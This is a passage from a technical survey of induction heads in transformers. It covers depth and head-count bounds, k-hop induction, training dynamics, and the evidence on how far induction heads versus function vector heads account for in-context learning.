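The argument requires Alice's part of the sum to be the same whichever bit Bob wants. In the first layer, the vector at $f_{i^*}$ contains no information about the question mark before it, so the heads cannot single out that position and must pass on a summary of all $k$ bits. In a two-layer model, a previous-token head can first write "the previous token was ?" at $f_{i^*}$. The key at that position then depends on Bob's marker, so Alice can no longer compute her part alone and the proof fails.

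### What the bound leaves open

The constant $C$ makes it hard to tell at what length the bound becomes a real obstacle. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, prove a similar bound with explicit numbers for a harder task. The model has to find earlier places where the last three tokens occurred in the same order, and estimate from them how often each token comes next. For texts of $T$ tokens from a three-token vocabulary, a one-layer transformer with $H$ heads and embedding dimension $d$ can do this accurately only if

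$$2pH + dp + 2 \;\ge\; T/3$$

With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the left side is 12,674, so the bound rules out a model of this size only for texts longer than about 38,000 tokens.

A one-layer model can also avoid such bounds by being wide enough. In a second paper, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) point out that a vector with as many dimensions as the text has tokens can hold the entire text. An MLP could then compute any function of it.

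So the theorems do not explain why small one-layer models fail at induction on short texts. Difficulty in training probably explains part of the failure. *Birth of a Transformer* reported that one-layer transformers were hard to train on an artificial induction task that two-layer transformers learned.

### Several lookups in a row

In the same paper, Sanford and colleagues extend the task to $k$-hop induction, in which the model uses the result of one lookup to start the next. Their example is the text

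**b a e b c a b e b d e a**

The last token is *a*. The most recent earlier *a* is at position 6, and the token after it is *b*, so one hop gives *b*. The second hop starts from this *b*, at position 7. The most recent *b* before it is at position 4, and the token after that is *c*, so two hops give *c*. The later *b* at position 9, which is followed by *d*, does not count because the second search runs backwards from position 7.

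It might seem that $k$ hops need $k$ rounds of lookup, one after another. In fact, a transformer with a single head per layer and a fixed embedding dimension can do it in

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. Two layers are enough for one hop, three for two hops, four for four hops and six for sixteen.

The saving is possible because a transformer performs the lookup at every position at once. After two layers, the last position holds *b* and position 7 holds *c*. A head in the third layer can attend from the last position to position 7 and copy *c*. After three layers, every position has a two-hop result, so the fourth layer can combine two of these into a four-hop result. Each further layer doubles the number of hops.

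Sanford and colleagues have to assume an unproven conjecture about distributed computing to show that this depth is necessary. The conjecture concerns a network of many machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds. It holds that such a network needs a number of rounds proportional to $\log N$ to distinguish one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of $N/2$ nodes. They prove that the network can simulate each layer of a transformer in a constant number of rounds, so a much shallower transformer for $k$-hop induction would solve the ring problem faster than the conjecture allows. The result applies when $k$ grows as a power of the text's length (up to its square root) and the number of heads times the embedding dimension grows more slowly than $k$.

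In their experiments, they trained transformers with 2 to 6 layers on 100-token texts from a four-letter alphabet, with up to 16 hops. The results agree with the formula. The four-layer model performed well up to 4 hops, the five-layer model up to 8 and the six-layer model up to 16. The trained models' attention patterns also resembled the intermediate lookups in the theoretical construction. These were small models trained only on this task, so the experiment shows that training can produce such circuits, but not that language models contain them.

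The benefit of depth depends on this parallel processing. A recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time, needs either at least $k$ layers or a width of at least the order of $N/k^6$ for a text of $N$ tokens. Similarly, a one-layer transformer that can write intermediate tokens before it answers has to write at least $k$ of them unless it is very large.

### Can more heads replace a layer?

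Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so adding more of them does not let one use another's result. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* that, in a model without MLPs, a single layer with $k$ heads cannot solve $(k+1)$-hop induction, no matter how wide its vectors are or how precisely it stores numbers.

The simplest case is one head and two hops. Consider four texts, determined by two bits $x$ and $y$:

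| $x$ | $y$ | Text | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a 0 b 1 ? a ? | a | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | a 0 b 1 ? b ? | b | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | a 1 b 0 ? a ? | a | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | a 1 b 0 ? b ? | b | 0 |

The correct answer is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. To get this right, the head has to give the token 0 a higher logit than the token 1 in the first and last rows, and a lower one in the two middle rows. (A tie would also count as 0.)

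The difference between the two logits is a fraction, as in Alice and Bob's problem. Its denominator is always positive, so only the numerator determines which token wins. The numerator is a sum with one term per position, and no position depends on both bits. It therefore has the form

$$g(x, y) = c + u(x) + v(y)$$

It follows that $g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(0,1) + g(1,0)$. But in a correct model the left side must be zero or more and the right side must be negative, so no choice of weights works.

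With $k$ heads, the fractions have different denominators. Multiplying through by the denominators gives a sum of products with $k$ factors each. Every factor depends on at most one bit, so each product leaves out at least one of the $k+1$ bits, and a similar cancellation shows that the task is impossible.

The result does not apply to ordinary one-hop induction, which would require only a single head. The limit on one-hop induction comes from width and precision, as in the theorem about Alice and Bob. The result also assumes there is no MLP, because an MLP could combine the two bits after the head has collected them.

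Enough heads can still make up for missing layers if the input length is fixed. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye prove that $2^n$ heads in one layer can compute any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits, and that almost all such functions need at least on the order of $2^n/n^2$ heads. They leave open whether there is a specific function that needs exponentially many heads in one layer but only a moderate number in a few layers.

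### Longer matches at constant depth

Trained induction heads often match several tokens, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in their two-layer model. *Transformers on Markov Data* studies whether longer matches need more layers or more heads. It uses Markov processes of order $k$, which are sequences where the probability of the next token depends on the last $k$ tokens. To predict well, the model has to find earlier occurrences of the last $k$ tokens and average over what followed them.

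A two-layer model can do this with $k$ heads in the first layer, each looking back a different number of positions. With only one head per layer, a model without MLPs or normalisation can collect the same information if each layer covers twice as many earlier tokens as the last, so the number of layers grows with $\log k$. But Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues also prove that a standard transformer needs only three layers with one head each, for any $k$.

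The construction packs the last $k$ tokens into one vector by weighting them with powers of two. Suppose the last three tokens, starting with the most recent, are A, B, A. With the weights 1, 2 and 4, A gets 1 + 4 = 5 and B gets 2, so the vector is (5, 2). No other sequence of three tokens gives the same vector, because every whole number has only one binary representation.

The model then has to find other positions with the vector (5, 2). The plain dot product of (5, 2) with itself is 29, but with (7, 0), the vector for A, A, A, it is 35, so the head would attend more to the wrong position. Layer normalisation solves this by scaling all vectors to the same length. The match then scores 1, and (7, 0) scores only about 0.93.

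The first layer computes this vector for the tokens up to each position, and the second layer computes it for the tokens before each position. The third layer compares the vector at the end of the text with those from the second layer and copies the tokens where they match. The proof shows that three layers are enough, but not that they are necessary.

The construction uses fewer layers but needs more precision, because its largest weights grow exponentially with $k$ and each number therefore needs about $k$ additional bits. The researchers prove that without layer normalisation, the depth of a model with one head per layer must grow with $\log k$, provided that all layers before the last attend purely by position. They observed purely positional attention in a model trained on sequences of order 1, but for higher orders the patterns depended partly on the tokens.

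In experiments, two-layer models with one head per layer learned sequences up to order 4, and three-layer models learned order 8, the highest tested. Earlier studies had suggested that models this shallow would need a number of heads proportional to the order $k$. The depth a task requires can therefore depend on a part of the architecture, such as normalisation, that accounts of circuits usually leave out.

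### Building half of the circuit into the architecture

If induction needs two layers only because a key has no information about the previous token, a model that receives this information in some other way should manage with one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* tested this with "smeared keys". In this design, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before it:

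$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \bigl(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\, k_{j-1}$$

The head learns the number $\alpha$ during training, and the function $\sigma$ converts it into a proportion between 0 and 1. In the text D A B C A, the key at B now contains part of the key of the first A. A head in the first layer can match the last A with that key, attend to B and copy B, without a previous-token head.

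Ordinary one-layer models showed little in-context learning, meaning that earlier text improved their later predictions much less than it did in deeper models. With smeared keys, one-layer models acquired this ability, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier in training than usual. This is consistent with the theorem about one layer, which assumes that a key depends on a single token. With smeared keys, the key at the bit Bob wants would depend on his marker, so Alice could not compute it alone.

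Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, change the other half of the circuit. They add a dedicated copying head next to the unembedding matrix, after the last layer. It compares the final vector at the current position with keys computed from the final vectors at earlier positions, and gives each token a probability equal to the total weight on the positions where it occurs. The model then mixes this with its usual prediction:

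$$p = (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{usual}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{copy}}$$

It learns when to copy by setting $\lambda$ separately for each position.

To see how this affects induction heads, Godey and Artzi gave 1.7-billion-parameter models 64 random tokens followed by an exact repetition. They counted a head as an induction head if, on average, it placed more than 0.3 of its attention on the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. Ordinary models had 13 to 15 such heads. The models with a copying head had 4, but they copied better. When the whole sequence was 2,048 tokens long, an ordinary model with full attention did worse on the repeated half than a uniform guess over the vocabulary, with a loss of 13.8 against 10.8. The corresponding model with a copying head predicted the repeated half almost perfectly.

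The copying head, which is outside the stack of layers, takes over much of the work of the induction heads. But like an induction head, it can find B only if some earlier component has added information about the preceding A to the vector at B.

The fall from 13–15 heads to 4 may have a second cause, because the copying head changes how the rest of the model trains. The gradient determines how each weight changes, and in the 135-million-parameter models it lost over 99% of its size as it passed back through the unembedding matrix into the layers. The copying head preserved up to 85% of its own gradient at early positions. When Godey and Artzi stopped this gradient from reaching the layers, most of the copying head's benefit disappeared. They did not test which of the remaining induction heads the models needed, and the count of induction heads depends on the threshold of 0.3.

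### How training assembles the circuit

Neither head does much for induction without the other, so it is not obvious how training, which improves the weights in small steps, can produce the pair.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) "clamped" parts of a small two-layer model, fixing selected activations throughout training to see how the other parts learned. For example, they made a head attend perfectly to the previous token from the beginning. They found that the sudden improvement during training came from the interaction between three parts: attention to the previous token, matching, and copying. They also found that one previous-token head could supply several induction heads, and that one induction head could draw on several previous-token heads.

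*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reached a similar division into three parts by mathematical analysis. In a simplified transformer, the weights stayed within a 19-dimensional subspace during training, and only three of these dimensions accounted for how the induction head formed. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the length of the text.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend this analysis to a wider class of tasks and to deeper models. In a two-layer model with one head per layer, they describe the relevant weights with 28 numbers, and find that learning concentrates on four of them:

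- $\alpha$ is the strength with which the first head attends to the previous token.
- $\beta$ is the strength with which the second head matches the current token with what the first head wrote.
- $\gamma$ is the strength with which the output layer uses the token that the second head copied.
- $\delta$ is the strength of associations memorised in the weights, such as "Turing" after "Alan".

The first three make up the induction circuit. When the researchers let training change only these four numbers, it proceeded much as it did without the restriction.

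Memorisation came first and slowed down the formation of the circuit. Once a model can predict "Turing" from memory, texts in which "Turing" follows "Alan" no longer give it a reason to improve at induction. Musat and colleagues calculate that the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v$$

of what it would be without memorisation. Here $f_r$ is the proportion of tokens too rare to memorise, and $f_v$ is the proportion of cases in which a common token has a different continuation from its usual one. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the circuit receives less than a fifth of the gradient. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair of tokens occurs three times in a long text instead of once, the gradient is about three times as large.

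These calculations assume a simplified model, with fixed value weights and, in the main analysis, no MLPs. The researchers prove that weights that start in the low-dimensional subspace stay there, but they have only experimental evidence that weights that start elsewhere move towards it.

### Three places for the same circuit

The order of the two heads is fixed, but their layers are not. A model with three layers and one head per layer can place the circuit in three ways:

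| Placement | Head in layer 1 | Head in layer 2 | Head in layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | previous-token head | induction head | not needed |
| Layers 1 and 3 | previous-token head | not needed | induction head |
| Layers 2 and 3 | not needed | previous-token head | induction head |

Musat and colleagues trained such models on a task that any of these circuits can solve, so a model could end up with one of them or a combination. To see what decides the outcome, they varied two of the model's initial weights. One, used by the circuit in layers 1 and 2, sets how strongly the layer-2 head matches against the output of layer 1. The other, used by the circuit in layers 2 and 3, sets how strongly the layer-3 head matches against the output of layer 2.

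The initial weights decided which circuit won, but a circuit's own weights were not the only ones that mattered. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when its own matching weight started out large. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large initial value for a weight that belongs to the circuit in layers 1 and 2. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need large initial values for both weights, including the one it does not use.

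Musat and colleagues suggest that this happens because some of the circuits share a head. Both circuits that start in layer 1 need the same previous-token head there, so progress on one also helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. It needs the layer-2 head to attend to the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs that head for matching. It also needs the layer-3 head to match against layer 2, while the circuit in layers 1 and 3 needs it to match against layer 1. A large initial weight for the circuit in layers 2 and 3 may therefore hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and let the one in layers 1 and 2 form instead.

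The boundaries between the outcomes fit this explanation. A small change in the initial weights could abruptly switch the winner between the circuit in layers 2 and 3 and either of the other two, but the change between those two, which cooperate, was gradual. The explanation is tentative because the researchers inferred it from the pattern of winners and the course of training. Clamping one circuit while the others train would test it more directly.

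The experiment does not show how often each placement would develop in ordinary training. The researchers chose the two initial weights deliberately, so the share of the map that a circuit occupies depends on the range of values they tried. Deeper models with several heads in each layer also have many more possible placements.

They also used their method to recover circuits from deeper models trained on two-hop induction. They removed the directions in the weights that didn't affect performance and examined what was left. The heads used the connections the task requires and a few others that slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A search that only lists the heads in a circuit would miss these extra connections.

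For one-hop induction, any of the three placements works, and the layer in which an induction head appears depends partly on the random initial weights. The placement matters when another component has to use the result. In the three-layer construction for two hops, the model must complete the first lookup by layer 2, because the head in layer 3 copies its result. A model whose only induction head is in layer 3 has no later layer for the second hop.

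## How much of in-context learning do induction heads explain?

Induction heads help a model whenever a text repeats itself. Some researchers believe they also explain most of in-context learning, the broader ability of language models to use earlier text in the prompt to predict better, without any change to their weights. The evidence for this depends heavily on how researchers measure in-context learning.

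### Two measures

Few-shot accuracy measures how well a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A prompt might list ten countries, each followed by its capital, and then an eleventh country on its own. The accuracy is the share of such prompts that the model completes correctly.

Token-loss difference does not require a task. A model's loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Researchers average the loss over many ordinary texts and compare an early position with a late one:

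$$\text{token-loss difference} = \text{loss at token 50} - \text{loss at token 500}$$

Loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the 2022 Anthropic paper that argued induction heads are important to in-context learning, measures this learning by the difference in loss between early and late tokens in the context. The researchers used this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but acknowledged that it doesn't isolate any particular ability.

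### The case from 2022

The Anthropic team studied 34 models at many points in their training. The smallest had one layer, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The team could not read the induction mechanism from the weights of models with MLPs, so it identified induction heads by measuring how heads attended and copied when given repeated sequences of random tokens.

In models with more than one layer, token-loss difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls this a phase change. It even caused a visible bump in the overall training loss, which averages over so many tokens that most new abilities don't noticeably affect it. One-layer models never formed induction heads.

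The models' predictions also changed as induction would suggest. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier occurrences of "Mrs". This new mistake is especially good evidence because a general improvement in the model would not explain it.

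The paper gives six arguments that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and the researchers graded the strength of each one:

| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture so that the heads form more easily shifts in-context learning too | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
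| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | no experiment |
| The same heads can also match abstract patterns | no grade | no grade | plausibility |
| The known mechanism should produce in-context learning | weak, mechanistic | no grade | no grade |
| Large models look like small ones in all these measurements | no grade | no grade | analogy |

The strongest evidence comes from over 50,000 ablations, each removing a single head. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. The team did not run these tests on its large models, where a full set would have taken a great deal of compute.

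The ablations also exposed a weakness of the measure, because removing most of the other heads *increased* the measured in-context learning. The researchers think this happens because a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge or by induction. If an ablation damages the general knowledge, induction can compensate late in a text, where there is more to copy, but not early on. The difference between token 50 and token 500 then grows, although the model has learned nothing more from the context.

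For large models, the paper gives examples of induction heads that do more than copy. One head in the 40-layer model matched patterns in lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number encodes whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the numbers of earlier lines in the same category, even if the words were different, compared with about 25% if attention were spread evenly across the four categories. The head also passed the test on random tokens. These few selected examples show what such heads can do, but they don't measure how much of in-context learning the heads account for.

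### What else might explain the phase change?

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes a possible confound. During the phase change, models may be learning to compose layers in general, which would make possible both induction heads and many other mechanisms that span several layers. Large models have more heads available for these other mechanisms, which could together contribute more to in-context learning in those models than induction does.

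The smeared-key experiment weakens this objection for small models, because its one-layer models acquired in-context learning without a second layer of heads to compose with. We can infer much less from it about large models, which might use both induction and other kinds of composition. The timing is also weaker evidence in large models, because the team had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each model's training.

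After the phase change, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had about the same token-loss difference. The larger model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage in the first ten tokens of a text, and token-loss difference doesn't count gains made before token 50. So it is a poor measure of what large models can learn from a short prompt.

### Function vector heads

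Two other research groups had independently found a different candidate mechanism for few-shot learning. Some heads write a compact representation of the task, called a function vector, into the residual stream. In the example with capitals, this vector would represent something like "give the capital of this country". If researchers add it to the stream while the model processes a prompt without useful examples, the model still performs the task.

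Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in few-shot prompts, so that France might be paired with Tokyo. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts for the same task, and measured how far this restored the correct answer:

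$$S_{FV} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled, head replaced}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{shuffled})$$

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by function vector score included none of the top 2% by induction score. In the other five, the overlap was 5–15%. The function vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than the induction heads.

However, the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. If removing the induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, the reason may therefore be that some of them also carried function vectors.

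To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation "with exclusion". When they ablated induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In a model with 1,024 heads, this protects about 20. They tested the models on 19 tasks.

Without exclusion, ablating induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did, but less than ablating function vector heads. With exclusion, in models above one billion parameters, ablating induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads still caused a large drop. The gap between induction heads and function vector heads was wider in larger models, and in the 70-million-parameter model the two mattered about equally. That may be one reason earlier studies, many of them on small models, attributed so much of in-context learning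 to induction heads.

By contrast, token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank in larger models. In the smallest models, ablating either kind of head had no more effect than ablating random heads.

These experiments are strong evidence that few-shot accuracy in larger models does not depend much on heads that only perform induction. They do not show that matching and copying are irrelevant to few-shot learning, because the exclusion leaves intact the heads that might combine induction with function vectors.

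### Why the two measures disagree

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated these ablations in three models of about three billion parameters and measured the effect on loss at each position in a text. Ablating function vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the effect then mostly levelled off, whereas the effect of ablating induction heads kept growing with position.

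Subtracting the loss at one position from the loss at another cancels any increase that ablation causes equally at both. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500. If ablating function vector heads adds 0.3 at both positions, the difference is still 0.4. If ablating induction heads adds 0.05 at token 50 and 0.2 at token 500, the difference falls to 0.25. In this example, ablating induction heads raises the loss less at both positions, but it is the only ablation that changes the difference.

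Similarly, in the one model of the three with a standard architecture, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads, yet ablating function vector heads did more damage even at late positions. A component can therefore account for most of the token-loss difference without being the model's most important way of using context.

### Heads that change their function

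Yin and Steinhardt also used saved checkpoints to follow individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising as the function vector heads developed.

Many of the heads that became function vector heads started out with high induction scores, which declined as their function vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

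One hypothesis is that learning induction helps a head develop into a function vector head. The head would first learn induction, which is simpler, and then replace it with a mechanism that is more useful for few-shot tasks. But some function vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, so not all of them can have developed this way.

Alternatively, a head may keep its induction mechanism and add others, which would lower its induction score because its attention now serves several purposes. However, ablating function vector heads without high induction scores still reduced few-shot accuracy, so the function vector mechanism does not seem to need induction in the same head. A more direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and see whether function vector heads still develop. Yin and Steinhardt proposed this experiment but did not run it.

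A head's layer does not determine its function. A head may perform induction at step 5,000 but not by the end of training, so a claim that its layer performs induction may become false.

### Induction over concepts and sentences

The test with repeated random tokens finds heads that match identical tokens. The same mechanism could match different tokens if earlier layers gave them similar representations. For instance, if "temple" in English and "Tempel" in German produced nearly the same vector, an induction head could use one to find the other.

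*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports a head that behaves this way in layer 7 of the 40-layer model. When given the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attends to the word in an earlier version that comes next in meaning, even where the word order differs. It passed the test for matching random tokens, but its copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copies literally. The researchers suspect that later layers process its output further. If so, induction over concepts needs more than two stages, because some layers must produce the shared representation and others turn the result back into a word.

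Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, found an induction circuit that works on whole sentences. They studied few-shot classification in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt contains several film reviews, each followed by "Label:" and a word such as "positive", and then a new review to classify. According to their account, the model proceeds in three steps:

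1. It gathers a summary of each review at the colon before the label. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, this summary builds up over roughly the first 28 layers.
2. Heads at the label copy the summary from the colon, so that the position of "positive" also holds information about the review.
3. Heads at the last colon compare the summary of the new review with the summaries stored at the labels, and copy the label from the best matches.

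The second step acts like a previous-token head and the third like an induction head, with a sentence in place of token A and a label in place of B. The copying in the second step happened even when the researchers gave a review the wrong label. Disabling the proposed steps seriously reduced accuracy, though Cho and colleagues also found other mechanisms working in parallel.

This result seems to conflict with the small role that Yin and Steinhardt found for induction heads, but the two studies differ. In classification, the correct label usually appears among the examples, so the model can copy it, which it can't do when asked for the capital of a country that isn't in the examples. Heads that compare summaries of sentences may also respond weakly to repeated random tokens, so a score based on such tokens could miss them.

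### Symbolic induction

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied an even more abstract kind of matching in Llama 3 70B. Each prompt contains two complete examples of a rule and a third example that lacks its last word. In "cat dog cat, sun key sun, pen map", the last word repeats the first, so the answer is "pen". Under a second rule, the last word repeats the middle one. Although the researchers chose the words at random, the model got 95% of the prompts right.

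They identified three groups of heads at different depths:

- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* at the last word of each example attend to the earlier copy of that word. They pass on its position in the example, so their output means "same as the first word" and not "cat".
- In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* at the end of the prompt attend to the last words of the complete examples and predict that the first word will repeat again.
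- In later layers, *retrieval heads* look up the first word of the unfinished example, which is "pen".

The researchers tested this account with a patching experiment. They paired the prompt above with "dog cat cat, key sun sun, map pen", which follows the second rule but has the same correct answer, "pen". When they copied the output of the symbolic induction heads from the second prompt into the first, the model shifted towards "map". Because "map" is not the answer to either prompt, the patched output must have encoded the instruction to repeat the middle word. Ablating any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, while ablating other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all heads were removed.

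The heads' scores for symbolic induction correlated weakly with their scores for ordinary induction (0.13) but strongly with their function vector scores (0.82). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. If this holds for other tasks, few-shot learning depends on a kind of induction that works with abstract roles and uses different heads from ordinary induction.

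The high correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the researchers calculated the function vector scores on the same two rules. Both tests therefore looked for heads whose output carries the rule in this one task. The heads may represent other tasks, such as naming capitals, differently. The outputs of the first two groups also contained some information about the specific words, so the roles were not completely abstract.

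### Induction heads that learn which match to use

An ordinary induction head has trouble when different tokens have followed the same token earlier in the context. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with artificial sequences. One example uses the blocks "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a" in random order. Within a block, *c* is followed by *a* if the block is "b c a" and by *b* if it is "c b a", so the model has to work out which block it is reading. Harder sequences group the blocks into larger repeating blocks.

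In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, some induction heads in later layers learned over the course of a sequence to attend to the continuation that fits the current block. Induction heads in earlier layers did not learn to distinguish the continuations. Ablating all the induction heads reduced performance to chance in the two smaller models and severely impaired the largest, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. This is causal evidence that pretrained models rely on induction heads for some in-context learning, at least on artificial texts with repeating patterns.

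The learning heads behaved similarly on ordinary sentences. One text mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, and San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, then says that after seeing the Alamo, the writer realised how much they liked "San". A head in layer 19 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an induction head in layer 2 attended about equally to both.

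Saanum and colleagues trained probes on the output of every head to find out how the later heads choose. Probes on several heads decoded with more than 90% accuracy whether the current block was the same as the previous one. Probes for the identity of the larger blocks were less accurate and worked only on heads in later layers.

One of the heads with high accuracy, in layer 13, simply attended to the previous token. When the researchers ablated it, an induction head in layer 14 still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its ability to choose the right block. So the head in layer 13 had supplied more than the identity of the previous token. It had probably also passed on information about the wider context that earlier layers had collected at that position. Some other component must have supplied the information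 for the remaining match, so this induction head depended on more than one earlier head.

### Recognising the source of a sequence

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced several circuits for in-context learning in a small two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences from $K$ first-order Markov chains with ten states and different transition probabilities. The model has to predict the next state from the earlier states in the sequence.

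The model can predict the next state by counting which states followed earlier copies of the current state, or by identifying which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and retrieving that chain's probabilities from its weights. Each strategy has a cruder version that uses only the frequencies of single states instead of pairs. The researchers found a circuit for each of the four strategies by replacing the information on one connection at a time with its average.

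Counting pairs is the work of an induction head that averages over all matches. The circuit that recognises a chain from pairs is different, and it uses both layers and both MLPs. Heads in the first layer copy the previous state to each position, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$. The second layer's attention averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state $s_n$ to predict the next one:

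$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

The first MLP is necessary because $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. If $\lambda$ only added one vector for the previous state and another for the current state, the average would depend on how often each state occurs but not on the order. The repeating sequences A B A B and A A B B would then have the same average, since both are half A and half B. As traced, all four circuits ran through an MLP, but the induction circuit can work without one.

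The average $\varphi_n$ acts much like a function vector. When Gibson and colleagues patched it from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the model's predictions followed the first chain's probabilities.

The number of chains determined which circuit the model used. With fewer than about 94, the model learned to recognise them and never formed an induction head. With more, it first formed an induction head and later replaced it with the recognition circuit if training continued long enough. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that above about 7,000 chains, the model would keep the induction head indefinitely because it could not store so many.

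The lower threshold seems to depend on which circuit forms first. Slowing the learning of attention to the previous state about doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the second MLP the chain's identity raised it tenfold.

The change from induction to a representation of the task resembles what happened to some heads in the Pythia models, but may have a different cause in models trained on ordinary language. The study also gives a reason to be cautious about inferring induction heads from behaviour. With a large enough $\varphi_n$ and enough training chains, a model with a simplified version of the recognition circuit and no induction head learned to predict unfamiliar chains nearly as well as counting pairs would.

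### Looped and grown models

Kapl and colleagues compared three models that each run 36 layers on every token. The first is a standard model with 36 separate layers. The second, called *depth-grown*, started training with four layers, and the researchers repeatedly copied four layers from the middle of the stack until it had 36. After each step, the copies trained independently. The third, called *looped*, runs ten layers, then a block of eight twice, then ten more, so it stores only 28. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

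The grown and looped models both had a larger token-loss difference than the standard model. For the looped model, this is partly because its loss was higher early in the text, and it stayed higher throughout. The grown model also started with a higher loss, but its loss fell below the standard model's after about 1,000 tokens.

Both models also relied more on induction heads. Ablating larger shares of induction heads, with exclusion, reduced few-shot performance and token-loss difference more in both than in the standard model. Function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three models. The relative importance of induction heads therefore depends on the architecture and training method as well as the measure.

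In the grown model, copying layers also helped determine where induction heads appeared. Its twelve strongest induction heads descended from four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of the twelve came from just two of those four. Heads descended from the same original head had the same head number and were in layers a multiple of four apart.

In a looped model, the same weights run at more than one step. The fifth layer of the repeated block is the model's 15th stored layer, and it runs at steps 15 and 23. Strong induction heads in the repeated block appeared in both passes, and Kapl and colleagues treated each pass of a head as a separate head when ablating them. Removing a head at step 23 leaves the same weights active at step 15, so "the head in layer 15" refers to two separate computations.

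Induction requires the previous-token head to run at an earlier step than the induction head, but not to be stored in an earlier layer. A previous-token head stored in layer 16 runs at step 16, so it could provide input to an induction head stored in layer 12, which runs for the second time at step 20. In principle, a single stored layer containing both heads could perform induction if the model ran it twice, because the induction head could read in the second pass what the previous-token head wrote in the first.

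## Which other circuits run through several layers?

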